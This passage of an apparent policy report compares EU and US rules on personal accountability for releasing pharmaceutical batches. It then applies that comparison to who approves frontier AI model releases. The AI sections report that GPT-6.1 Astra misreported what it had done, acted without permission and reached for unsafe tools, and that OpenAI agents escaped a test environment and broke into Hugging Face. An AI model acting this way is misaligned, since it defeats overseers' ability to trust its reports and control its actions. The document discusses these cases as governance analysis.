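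For tablets, the main steps in eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* are:

1. Staff sample and test each lot of ingredients, and the unit decides whether production may use it. The company may accept a supplier's results if it runs at least one identity test itself and regularly checks that the supplier's results are reliable.
2. Production staff record each significant step and identify the people who carried it out and checked it.
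3. The laboratory tests the finished batch, including the identity and strength of each active ingredient.
4. The unit reviews and approves all the production and control records before the batch leaves.

The company must reject a batch that fails its specification, though it may reprocess the material and test it again. Section 211.192 (eCFR, *Production record review*) also requires it to investigate any failure or unexplained discrepancy thoroughly, even if it has already shipped the batch, and to include other batches that may have the same fault.

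Under Part 210, a quality unit can be "any person or organizational element" that the company designates (eCFR). In a very small firm it may be one employee. The people in it need the education, training and experience, "or any combination thereof", to do their work. An experienced engineer with no pharmacy or chemistry degree could therefore run an American quality unit, although Article 49 would normally bar the same person from becoming a QP. The FDA does not have to approve the appointment, and Part 211 does not require the company to notify the FDA when it replaces the head of the unit.

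Part 211 does not require anyone to vouch personally for the whole batch, from the active substance to the carton. American batch records do name many of the people involved, so an investigator can usually find out who weighed an ingredient and who checked the weight.

### How the FDA enforces the rules

A medicine made in breach of any of these regulations is legally "adulterated", even if nothing is wrong with it. If a warehouse ships a batch of defect-free tablets before the quality unit has reviewed the records, the company has sold an adulterated drug. Both the drug and the person responsible for the failure are subject to regulatory action.

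The FDA usually begins with an inspection and a list of observations. It can follow these with a public warning letter or block imports, as it did with Huahai's valsartan. It must go to court to seize goods or to close a production line by injunction. It refers criminal cases to the Department of Justice, which decides whether to prosecute.

Failure to investigate seems to have been common among quality units. The trade news item *Production Record Review* counted 39 warning letters to drug manufacturers in one year, after 41 in fiscal 2010, and found section 211.192 the most frequently cited rule for the fourth time. The typical complaint was that a firm had not thoroughly investigated a batch that failed its specification. These figures are old and cover only companies that the FDA had decided to warn.

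Part 211 also makes it harder for executives to remain ignorant of problems. The company must have procedures for notifying responsible officials in writing of recalls, FDA inspection findings and certain investigations, if they are not already involved. An executive who ignores such a notice is in a weak position if prosecutors later ask how he or she responded.

### Dotterweich and Park

The criminal offences are in the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The Act prohibits selling adulterated or misbranded (falsely or inadequately labelled) medicines across state lines, and also prohibits "causing" this to happen. The penalties depend on intent and on the offender's record:

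| Offence | Does the prosecutor have to prove intent? | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| First violation | No | One year in prison and a fine of $100,000, or $250,000 if someone died |
| Violation with intent to defraud or mislead | Yes | Three years in prison and a fine of $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if that is more |
| Violation after an earlier conviction under the Act | No | The same three years and fine |

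A first violation without intent is a misdemeanour, the less serious class of crime. A violation committed with intent or after a prior conviction is a felony. An executive who has one conviction can therefore commit a felony without knowing anything about the new violation.

This liability extends to managers under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in two cases. Gurney, Shapiro and Mays describe both cases in *The Crime of Doing Nothing* from the point of view of lawyers who defend drug companies.

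Dotterweich was the general manager of a company that bought medicines wholesale, repackaged them and sold them under its own label. To fill one physician's order, the company shipped a product that contained an ingredient no longer in the official formula and another that was weaker than its label stated. Dotterweich's only involvement in the shipment was running the business and having given general instructions to fill physicians' orders. The jury convicted him on three counts and acquitted the company.

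An appeal court overturned the convictions, but in 1943 the Supreme Court restored them by five votes to four. The majority held that Congress had put the risk on people who were otherwise innocent but stood "in responsible relation to a public danger". Anyone with a responsible share in the prohibited transaction could be guilty. The Court declined to define such a share and trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to apply the test sensibly.

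Park was the president of a food chain with more than 35,000 employees and almost 900 stores. Over three years, FDA inspectors repeatedly found signs of rodents at two of its warehouses and told the company. Prosecutors charged the company and Park with five misdemeanours. The company pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial, where he admitted he was responsible for sanitary storage "in the entire operation of the company". The jury convicted him, and the trial court fined him $50 on each count.

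The appeal court wanted the jury to find wrongful conduct by Park himself, such as gross negligence. In 1975 the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the Act imposes a duty to find and correct violations and, above all, to set up measures to prevent them. Prosecutors must show that the defendant's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that the defendant failed to do so. A job title alone is not enough, but Gurney and colleagues quote a judge who thought the difference "arguably no wider than a corporate bylaw".

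### The defence of impossibility

The Court in Park accepted that the Act does not require the "objectively impossible". An officer can bring evidence that he or she was powerless to prevent the violation, and prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had the power to prevent it.

Valsartan shows where the limit of executives' liability might lie. The chief executive of an American company that pressed tablets from Huahai's valsartan in 2014 could argue that NDMA was not in the specification and that nobody in the company had reason to look for it. Huahai's own managers would find this argument harder to make, because they knew about the unidentified peak.

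Some lower courts have allowed officers to argue that they took "extraordinary care" and still could not prevent the violation. Gurney and colleagues found no published case in which this defence had succeeded. In a 1976 case, an appeal court refused to let the jury consider an impossibility defence, because a person with far less than the highest standard of foresight would have seen that the contamination was preventable.

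### Who has been convicted, and on what basis

For three decades after Park, prosecutors rarely used the doctrine. They revived it in the case of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, whose executives pleaded guilty in 2007 to misdemeanours over the company's unlawful marketing. The charging documents recorded that the executives did not agree they had personal knowledge of the violations. They paid a combined $34.5 million, and federal health programmes excluded each of them. The federal prosecutor in charge told the Senate that the evidence supported only misdemeanours.

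Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues, also defence lawyers, reviewed the following decade of cases in *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* (2018). They concluded that prosecutors had mostly pursued officers who allegedly knew of the violations, took part in them or ignored obvious warnings. Although a conviction might not require proof of intent, there was ample evidence of it at sentencing.

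Jack and Peter DeCoster, father and son, ran an egg company whose salmonella-contaminated eggs sickened thousands of people. In pleading guilty, they admitted only that the company had shipped contaminated eggs and that they held positions of authority. At sentencing, prosecutors presented evidence that the two had ignored positive salmonella tests and known that employees had bribed agriculture inspectors. The judge sentenced each to three months in prison, and an appeal court upheld the sentences in 2016.

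There was less evidence of this kind against Shaun Thaxter, chief executive of Indivior, which sold Suboxone Film, a treatment for opioid addiction. In 2011 and 2012 a manager sent the Massachusetts Medicaid programme misleading figures on how often children were accidentally exposed to the drug. Thaxter pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour for failing to prevent or correct this. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the government did not allege that he had any part in sending the figures, and he approved a corrective letter in 2015. In October 2020 the judge sentenced him to six months in prison and ordered him to pay a $100,000 fine and forfeit $500,000. Ropes & Gray warned that the plea might be a negotiated result that concealed stronger evidence.

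The Magellan case concerned blood-lead testing devices that gave falsely low results for thousands of children and other patients. Insurance Journal's *Third Magellan Diagnostics Exec Pleads Guilty Over Lead-Test Device Defect* (2025) reported that three former executives pleaded guilty in March 2025, the chief executive about a month before her trial was due to begin. All three were convicted of felonies. The convictions of the chief executive and the chief operating officer rested on intent to mislead, and the conviction of the director of quality assurance and regulatory affairs rested on false statements.

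Johnson, a former FDA lawyer, presents the case as a continued use of the Park doctrine in *United States v. Winslow, United States v. Maleknia, United States v. Daoust*. The defendants were senior officers, but the doctrine was unnecessary for the felony charges because prosecutors alleged that the executives had known about the fault and hidden it. None of the three went to prison. The longest sentence was a year of home detention, and the fines ranged from $600 to $20,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements and FDCA Violations*.

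The ExThera case also rests on intent. The company made a blood filter that a clinic in Antigua used on cancer patients. In March 2026, the Department of Justice's *Former ExThera Medical Corporation Executive Admits to Concealing Patient Deaths from FDA* announced that the former chief regulatory officer, Sanja Ilic, had agreed to plead guilty to hiding reportable events from the FDA, including two deaths. The company had just secured $10 million and might have lost further business if the deaths had become known.

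| Case | Basis of the conviction | Intent or knowledge needed? | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue, 2007 | Misdemeanour | No | Payments and exclusion from federal programmes |
| DeCoster, upheld 2016 | Misdemeanour | No, but the judge relied on what they knew | Three months in prison each |
| Thaxter, 2020 | Misdemeanour | No | Six months in prison |
| Magellan, 2025 | Felonies | Yes | Home detention or probation, and fines |
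| ExThera, 2026 | Felony, agreed plea | Yes | Maximum of three years; none imposed when prosecutors announced the plea |

The harshest sentences in the table did not go to the people who admitted the worst intent. Thaxter went to prison without admitting any intent, while the Magellan executives, who had misled the FDA about inaccurate tests, avoided prison.

Gary Osborn's case most resembles a QP's situation. He owned a compounding pharmacy, which prepares medicines to order, and was its pharmacist-in-charge. The pharmacy sold doses of a pain medicine that were too strong or too weak, and three patients died. Prosecutors did not allege that Osborn knew about the faulty doses or about safety violations in general. They relied on his responsibility for procedures, equipment and training, and asked for a prison sentence in 2012, but he received only a fairly small financial penalty.

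### The due process objection

A crime normally requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. Gurney and colleagues object that an officer convicted under Park may have had neither. The FDA, in a description of the doctrine quoted by the law firm Emord, confirms that it can recommend prosecution "without proof that the corporate official acted with intent or even negligence". Gurney and colleagues add that no chief executive can watch thousands of employees, and that for many the damage to their careers is done once prosecutors announce the charge.

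The main restraint is therefore the prosecutors' judgement. In 2011 the FDA published criteria for recommending such cases but stated that they did not bind the agency. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Finally Releases “Non-binding” Park Doctrine Criteria* concluded that they were not really criteria. Bentivoglio and colleagues would like the Department of Justice to publish standards, warn officers before charging them, and let them present evidence and appeal to senior officials. They also point out that nobody can count the cases in which prosecutors used the threat of a charge to obtain some other plea.

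In Dotterweich, the Supreme Court reasoned that somebody must bear the risk of a dangerous medicine, and that Congress preferred to place it on people who can find out what their company is doing, because patients cannot. In Park, the Court added that an officer is guilty only if he or she failed in a duty and had the power to perform it. This reasoning is convincing for an executive who could have hired more inspectors and did not, but less convincing for one who had a sound system and one dishonest employee.

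The objection is more serious when the penalty is prison. The DeCosters argued that a prison sentence based only on their supervisory position violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process and its ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The appeal court rejected both arguments and refused to treat the DeCosters as "mere unaware corporate executive[s]". One of the two judges in the majority wrote separately that the doctrine requires something like negligence, and the third judge dissented. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

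In a later case over a sinus device made by Acclarent, a jury acquitted two executives of felonies but convicted them of ten misdemeanours. The trial judge expressed some concern about convicting people who knew nothing of the violations, but found that these defendants had taken part personally. Courts have allowed prison for officers who ignored warnings, but it is much less certain whether the Constitution allows it for an officer who was neither aware nor careless. Courts rarely have to decide that question when defendants plead guilty, as Thaxter did.

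### The same bad batch in Hesse and Ohio

The blood-thinning tablets from the German example were labelled 5 mg but contained 8 mg. Suppose a company in Ohio makes the same mistake and its laboratory also correctly measures 8 mg.

If an employee of the quality unit approves the batch after reading only a summary marked "complies", the unit has broken section 211.192, which requires it to review all the records. Prosecutors in Hesse would investigate the QP and have to prove negligence, whereas prosecutors in Ohio could charge the employee, the head of the unit and the chief executive with misdemeanours without showing that any of them had been careless.

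Prosecutors would probably not charge all three. Judging by the cases that Bentivoglio and colleagues reviewed, prosecutors would look for warnings. A chief executive who had refused three requests from the head of the unit for more reviewers would be an obvious target. Here the American rule reaches further than the German Medicines Act, whose penal sections do not cover a manager who leaves the QP too little time to read the records.

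Now suppose everyone was careful, but a machine failed for the last ten minutes of the run and the samples all came from tablets pressed earlier. The German QP did nothing wrong and should not be convicted. The Ohio batch is still adulterated, so the chief executive would need to argue that preventing the fault was impossible. She might well avoid a charge, but she would depend on the prosecutor's restraint or on a defence that has rarely succeeded.

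In the worst case, someone knowingly releases the defective batch. The Hessian QP who signs despite the result of 8 mg could face between one and ten years in prison. In Ohio, the chief executive might order the warehouse to ship the batch with its original label after the quality unit has rejected it. That would be a felony if prosecutors proved intent to mislead, with a maximum of three years in prison for each count. Prosecutors could also add charges such as conspiracy and wire fraud, which they initially brought against the Magellan executives (Department of Justice).

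The head of the quality unit would be safer than the chief executive. Gurney and colleagues think a second-tier executive who tried to prevent a violation and was overruled would at least have a defence worth putting to a jury. The court in Lyon was less lenient and convicted a French pharmacist who had protested in many letters.

KV Pharmaceutical distributed oversized morphine tablets that contained too much of the drug. In 2011, prosecutors charged its chief executive, Marc Hermelin, with misdemeanours. They alleged that he told employees to write as little as possible about the problem and tried to take over the role of the quality control team. They did not allege that he knew about the tablets when the company shipped them.

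### Six points of comparison

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who is named | One QP certifies each batch | The company designates a quality unit; prosecutors choose which executives to charge |
| When | Before sale | The unit decides before sale; executives answer after a violation, whether or not it harmed anyone |
| Fault required | Depends on national law; German law requires intent or negligence, while French courts presume fault | None for a first misdemeanour |
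| Qualification | Degree in a listed science and normally two years' experience | Whatever education, training and experience the job needs |
| Power to stop a sale | No sale without the QP's certification | No release without the unit's approval |
| How often penalties fall | Few published cases and no EU-wide count | Few cases, but prosecutors publicise them |

An American quality unit and a European QP have almost the same power on paper to stop a sale. The QP has a better formal position, because a European company must report a change of QP, while an American company can replace the head of its quality unit without telling the regulator. But the head of an American unit may have a boss with more reason to listen, since a chief executive who overrides the unit risks being personally convicted.

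The EU and American systems differ most on staff qualifications. The EU checks them before the batch is made, which matters if only a chemist would notice the fault. The American rule lets the company choose the quality unit's staff and relies on inspectors to discover incompetent units. But the FDA can find fault with a unit's decisions, and a degree that a QP earned 20 years ago does not prove that he or she understands today's process.

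How often executives are penalised is hard to estimate, because the number who could have been charged is unknown. The law firm Cooley counted at least six criminal cases since 2011 over unreported adverse events, besides the Magellan and ExThera cases. It saw the ExThera charge as a shift from charging chief executives towards charging the staff directly responsible for regulatory work. If that continues, American quality and regulatory managers will face a risk closer to the QP's, though the charges so far have mainly been for concealment.

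Convictions without proof of intent may become even rarer. Cooley notes that President Trump's executive order of May 2025 described strict liability for regulatory offences as generally disfavoured. The order does not change the Act, and a later administration could reverse it. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) describes a reorganisation of the Department of Justice and staff cuts there and at the FDA, which may affect how many cases the government can pursue.

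A batch of tablets made in Ohio for the German market needs both the quality unit's approval and a QP's certification, despite the mutual recognition agreement.

### Does either system produce fewer bad batches?

The prosecutions and warning letters do not allow a fair comparison, because they record only what the authorities discovered and chose to pursue.

European QPs and American quality units both missed the contamination of valsartan, which came from an unforeseen chemical reaction. This one case cannot show which system is better at catching common faults, such as a wrong dose or a mislabelled carton.

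Comparing recall numbers would also be misleading. A country with more recalls may have worse factories, or its companies and inspectors may be better at finding faults. The authorities may also have different thresholds for a recall. And because a single Indian factory can supply both markets, a clean record in Europe might be due to an FDA inspection, or the other way round.

A better study would compare batches from factories that make the same product for both markets. It would record how many batches the quality unit approved but the QP refused, why the QP refused them, and how many defects patients or pharmacists later found per million packs sold. If QPs almost never refused a batch that the unit had approved, the extra signature would add little at those factories, unless the unit had been more careful because it knew a QP would check the batch.

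## Who approves the release of a frontier AI model today

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a frontier model it had planned to launch in October. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI had designed Astra to carry out longer tasks with less human help, in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex. The decision looks like a QP's refusal to certify a batch, except that nobody had a legal duty to approve the model. The news reports do not identify who made the final decision.

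### The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's own researchers tested the model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that it fell short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. It sometimes misreported what it had or had not done, so a user who asked it to repair a program might have read that it had checked the result when it had not. It also carried out tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

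GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The newspaper could not establish which ones. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, also reported Jain saying that the bar is particularly high for models released to users.

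Jain gave no figure for this standard. A QP checks tablets against limits that a regulator has approved, whereas OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and judged the results itself.

OpenAI still expects to use the model as the basis for more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desired behaviour, and for new models in the GPT-6 series, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). A drug factory can similarly reprocess a failed batch, but it has to test the new batch against the same specification, whereas OpenAI can change its standard in the meantime.

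### The rule behind the decision

A safety framework is an AI developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what must be in place before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

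Lying to users about finished work is not one of the three areas, and the framework covers it only indirectly. If a model is highly capable in one of these areas and can also act alone for long periods, OpenAI wants a report on safeguards against the model itself causing harm. The report can include the argument that the model consistently follows instructions, but the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra would have undermined that argument. Jain's published remarks refer to the company's standards without citing a clause of the framework.

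The framework was also out of date by then. OpenAI was already rewriting it in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could stop its own staff from using the model.

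OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's newer practice. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, "may" review these decisions, whereas a QP's certification is always required.

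Release can also be partial, which the certificate for a batch of tablets does not provide for. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it planned to give only a group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, chief executive Sam Altman or a person he designates makes the final decision on whether to release a model and accepts any remaining risk. The reports quote Jain, who may have been the designated person or may only have advised Altman.

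OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. Altman or his designee appoints its members and chair, and the members serve for one year at a time. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", because the leadership can decide without it. The group therefore has less power than a QP, who can at least refuse to certify a batch in the register. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

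Under the framework, employees can report suspected breaches, which OpenAI has committed to investigate, and can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. A QP asked to certify a batch that a colleague has refused might benefit from a similar right.

Under one clause, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. A QP cannot certify a substandard batch on the grounds that another company sells a worse product.

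The people who judge safety also work close to those who build the models. When the previous safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, resigned in July 2026, Jain took over on an interim basis, and the safety department began to report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reported that Mark Chen, the head of research, defended the merger as a way to involve safety staff earlier in decisions about models and launches. Early involvement is an advantage, since a QP who learns of a process change only from the batch record learns of it late. But GMP requires quality control to be separate from production, and Jain's department has no such separation from research.

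### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Responsible Scaling Officer is closer to the QP. Under the May 2025 version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer's duties include approving training and release decisions. For a model near a dangerous threshold, the officer and the chief executive decide together whether the evidence is good enough. Before going ahead, they share the decision and the underlying report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects part of the board. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so details of the procedure may have changed.

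On paper the officer can block a release, because both people must agree to it. The 2025 version does not cover what happens if they disagree, and it does not give the officer a fixed term or protection against removal. In October 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the post. A co-founder is harder to sideline than a salaried QP, but he also owns part of the company. EU medicines law allows the same conflict of interest when the owner of a small factory acts as its QP.

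Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on committees to approve releases. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body, such as the laboratory's AGI Safety Council, must find the safety case adequate before release. The framework does not make any individual responsible for signing.

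| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance body |
| Identifiable person | The chief executive, but not necessarily the designee | Yes, both | No |
| Power to block | Chief executive; the board can reverse a decision | Either of the two, on paper | The governance body |
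| Protection from dismissal for refusing | None specific to the role | None specific to the role | None specific to the role |
| Accountability outside the firm | Published results, outside assessors, general law | Published reports, outside reviews, general law | Published reports, general law |

Comparisons of these frameworks rely on what companies choose to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of its four headings was risk governance, which includes who decides. According to the study, lawmakers increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account, so companies now have more to gain from vague wording.

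### Four outside assessors

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its safety work from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment evaluations. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

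The agreements allow the assessors to publish their findings but not to stop a release. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the terms for Apollo, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

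Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told WXPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment.

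In the pharmaceutical industry, an audit report goes to a manufacturer whose QP must decide whether to rely on it. No one at OpenAI has a comparable duty for the reports on its models. If a report contained a critical finding about a model, the public and the leadership would learn of it, but the leadership could still release the model.

### What the laws require

None of the main AI laws requires a named person to approve a frontier model before release.

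| Rule | What the developer must do | Signature for each release | Who pays for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | No | The provider: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | No | The developer: up to $1 million per violation |
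| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents | No | The developer: up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside assessment | No | Nobody |

The EU AI Act comes closest to medicines law, because the European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider does not need the Commission's approval before releasing it. An individual can be a "provider" under the Act, but companies build the frontier models, so any fine falls on the company.

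Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to sending the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that explains why the risk is acceptable. They also agree to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and auditing systemic risks. The executive who monitors the risks must not also run research or product development. The companies promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about such risks.

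OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns compliance in Europe to OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee systemic risk, and compliance in California to OpenAI OpCo LLC. The Irish directors are identifiable people, but they oversee a process and do not certify each model. Their position resembles that of the responsible pharmacist in a French subsidiary, though French law gives that pharmacist independent powers. The framework does not specify who monitors the risks for the Irish company, so it is unclear whether Jain's place under the research vice president is compatible with the code.

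California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that breaks its own rules also breaks the law, and the company would pay any fine. JD Supra's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* lists reports on critical safety incidents and whistleblower protections among the law's other requirements. Within weeks, a watchdog group made the first public accusation, claiming that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

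SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, including when they report concerns to a manager with authority over them. A safety chief who wrote to the chief executive opposing a release might therefore be safe from retaliation. But the concern must be about a breach of the Act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. OpenAI describes a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model that misreports its own work could easily be unfit for release without posing a risk that large. No law in the table requires a safety chief who loses such an argument to notify the regulator, as a French pharmacist must.

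If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October and described its faults honestly, it might well have complied with SB 53, which would have required it to follow its own framework and publish a report. In Europe it would also have had to justify the risk to the AI Office. The faults could have led to a dispute over the report or the justification, but neither document would have needed a responsible person's signature.

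Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits. An audit can show whether a developer followed its procedures over a period, but it does not replace the decision to release a particular model, just as a factory's GMP certificate does not replace a QP's signature.

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed on internal controls and outside assessment. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law, but OpenAI cited it when announcing the four assessors. State prosecutors can also use a chief executive's broken public promise about safety as evidence that the company misled its customers.

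### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which both apply to businesses of any kind. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. His office told the Los Angeles Times that he had served a subpoena in September but OpenAI had not answered his detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

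Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. It could count violations differently, for example by the number of people affected. The other remedies would probably matter more. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

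OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Huahai defended itself similarly over valsartan, but the FDA could hold it to GMP. No regulator has set a comparable standard for testing AI models, so a court would have to decide largely for itself what reasonable care required.

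### The certificate in SB 1047

California once came close to requiring a personal signature. In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models. The version the state Senate passed in May required developers to certify their compliance every year to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign under penalty of perjury. A developer could avoid most of the duties by certifying, also under penalty of perjury, that its model could not have certain hazardous capabilities.

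Perjury means knowingly stating something false as true, and in California it can bring up to four years in prison. That is a higher maximum than a German QP faces for intentionally releasing a substandard medicine, except in particularly serious cases. But the German QP can also go to prison for releasing one carelessly, while an officer who signed in good faith and was wrong would not have committed perjury. The certificate also covered a year of the company's conduct, whereas a QP signs for one batch.

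Start-up investors led the opposition to this clause. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies, asked founders to sign a letter claiming that AI developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Wiener replied that this was false, because only a deliberate lie would be perjury. Other opponents of the bill, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had broader objections, including that it would harm innovation and that the subject should be left to federal law.

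Wiener was right about the offence, but the opponents' worry was partly justified. The bill at that stage required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, and experts disagreed about how anyone could provide it. An officer would have had to sign a statement about unsettled science, knowing that a prosecutor might later treat the company's internal doubts as proof that the officer had lied. The QP's task is easier in this respect because a tablet's specification is a list of numbers. Start-ups had less reason to worry, since the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and expensive modifications of them.

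Supporters of the bill included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who argued for its safety duties as a whole. The argument for the perjury clause was that companies should not be able to lie to the state about dangerous models with few consequences. Without a penalty, a busy executive could easily sign a certificate without reading it.

In August 2024 Wiener amended the bill, partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic. The amendments removed the criminal penalty, which had threatened prison for a false compliance statement. Wiener said that opponents had misrepresented the clause and that civil penalties would deter lying well enough. The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". A senior officer still had to sign an annual statement of compliance, now addressed to the attorney general.

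Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings, so the veto does not show that the signature was unacceptable. He set up a working group instead, as Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) recounts. The legislature drew on the group's report for SB 53, which protects employees who speak up but does not require an officer to certify anything.

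### Claims against a chief executive

Florida is trying to hold an individual liable without any such certificate. In June 2026 the state sued five OpenAI companies and Altman personally, seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The suit concerns harm, including to children, that the state attributes to ChatGPT. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct" as founder and chief executive. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, public nuisance, and a fraudulent misrepresentation claim against OpenAI alone.

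American courts normally hold executives liable for a company's wrongs only if they personally committed, ordered or allowed them, not just because of their position. The responsible corporate officer doctrine is an exception under a statute on food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics, and it does not cover chatbots.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published model bills in 2026 that would make developers liable for harm. Such laws would make it easier to claim against the company, but a clause that names only the developer does not cover its chief executive. Unless a legislature adds a clause on officers, a claimant would still have to prove the executive's own part in the harm, as Florida must with Altman. The *Preparedness Framework* might help Florida do so, since it makes Altman or his designee responsible for accepting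 the remaining risk of each model it covers.

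## A personal release certificate for a frontier AI model, worked through

In 2026, investors, lawyers and lawmakers published proposals to make people answer for dangerous AI models. None of the proposals discussed below gives one named person a licence, a duty to sign for each model and the power to stop a release by refusing to sign. The yearly certificate in California's SB 1047 came closest, before Wiener removed the penalty of perjury and Newsom vetoed the bill.

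### Proposals for personal liability

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has the harshest penalties. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators of AI agents to be criminally and civilly liable when the agents hack other systems (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

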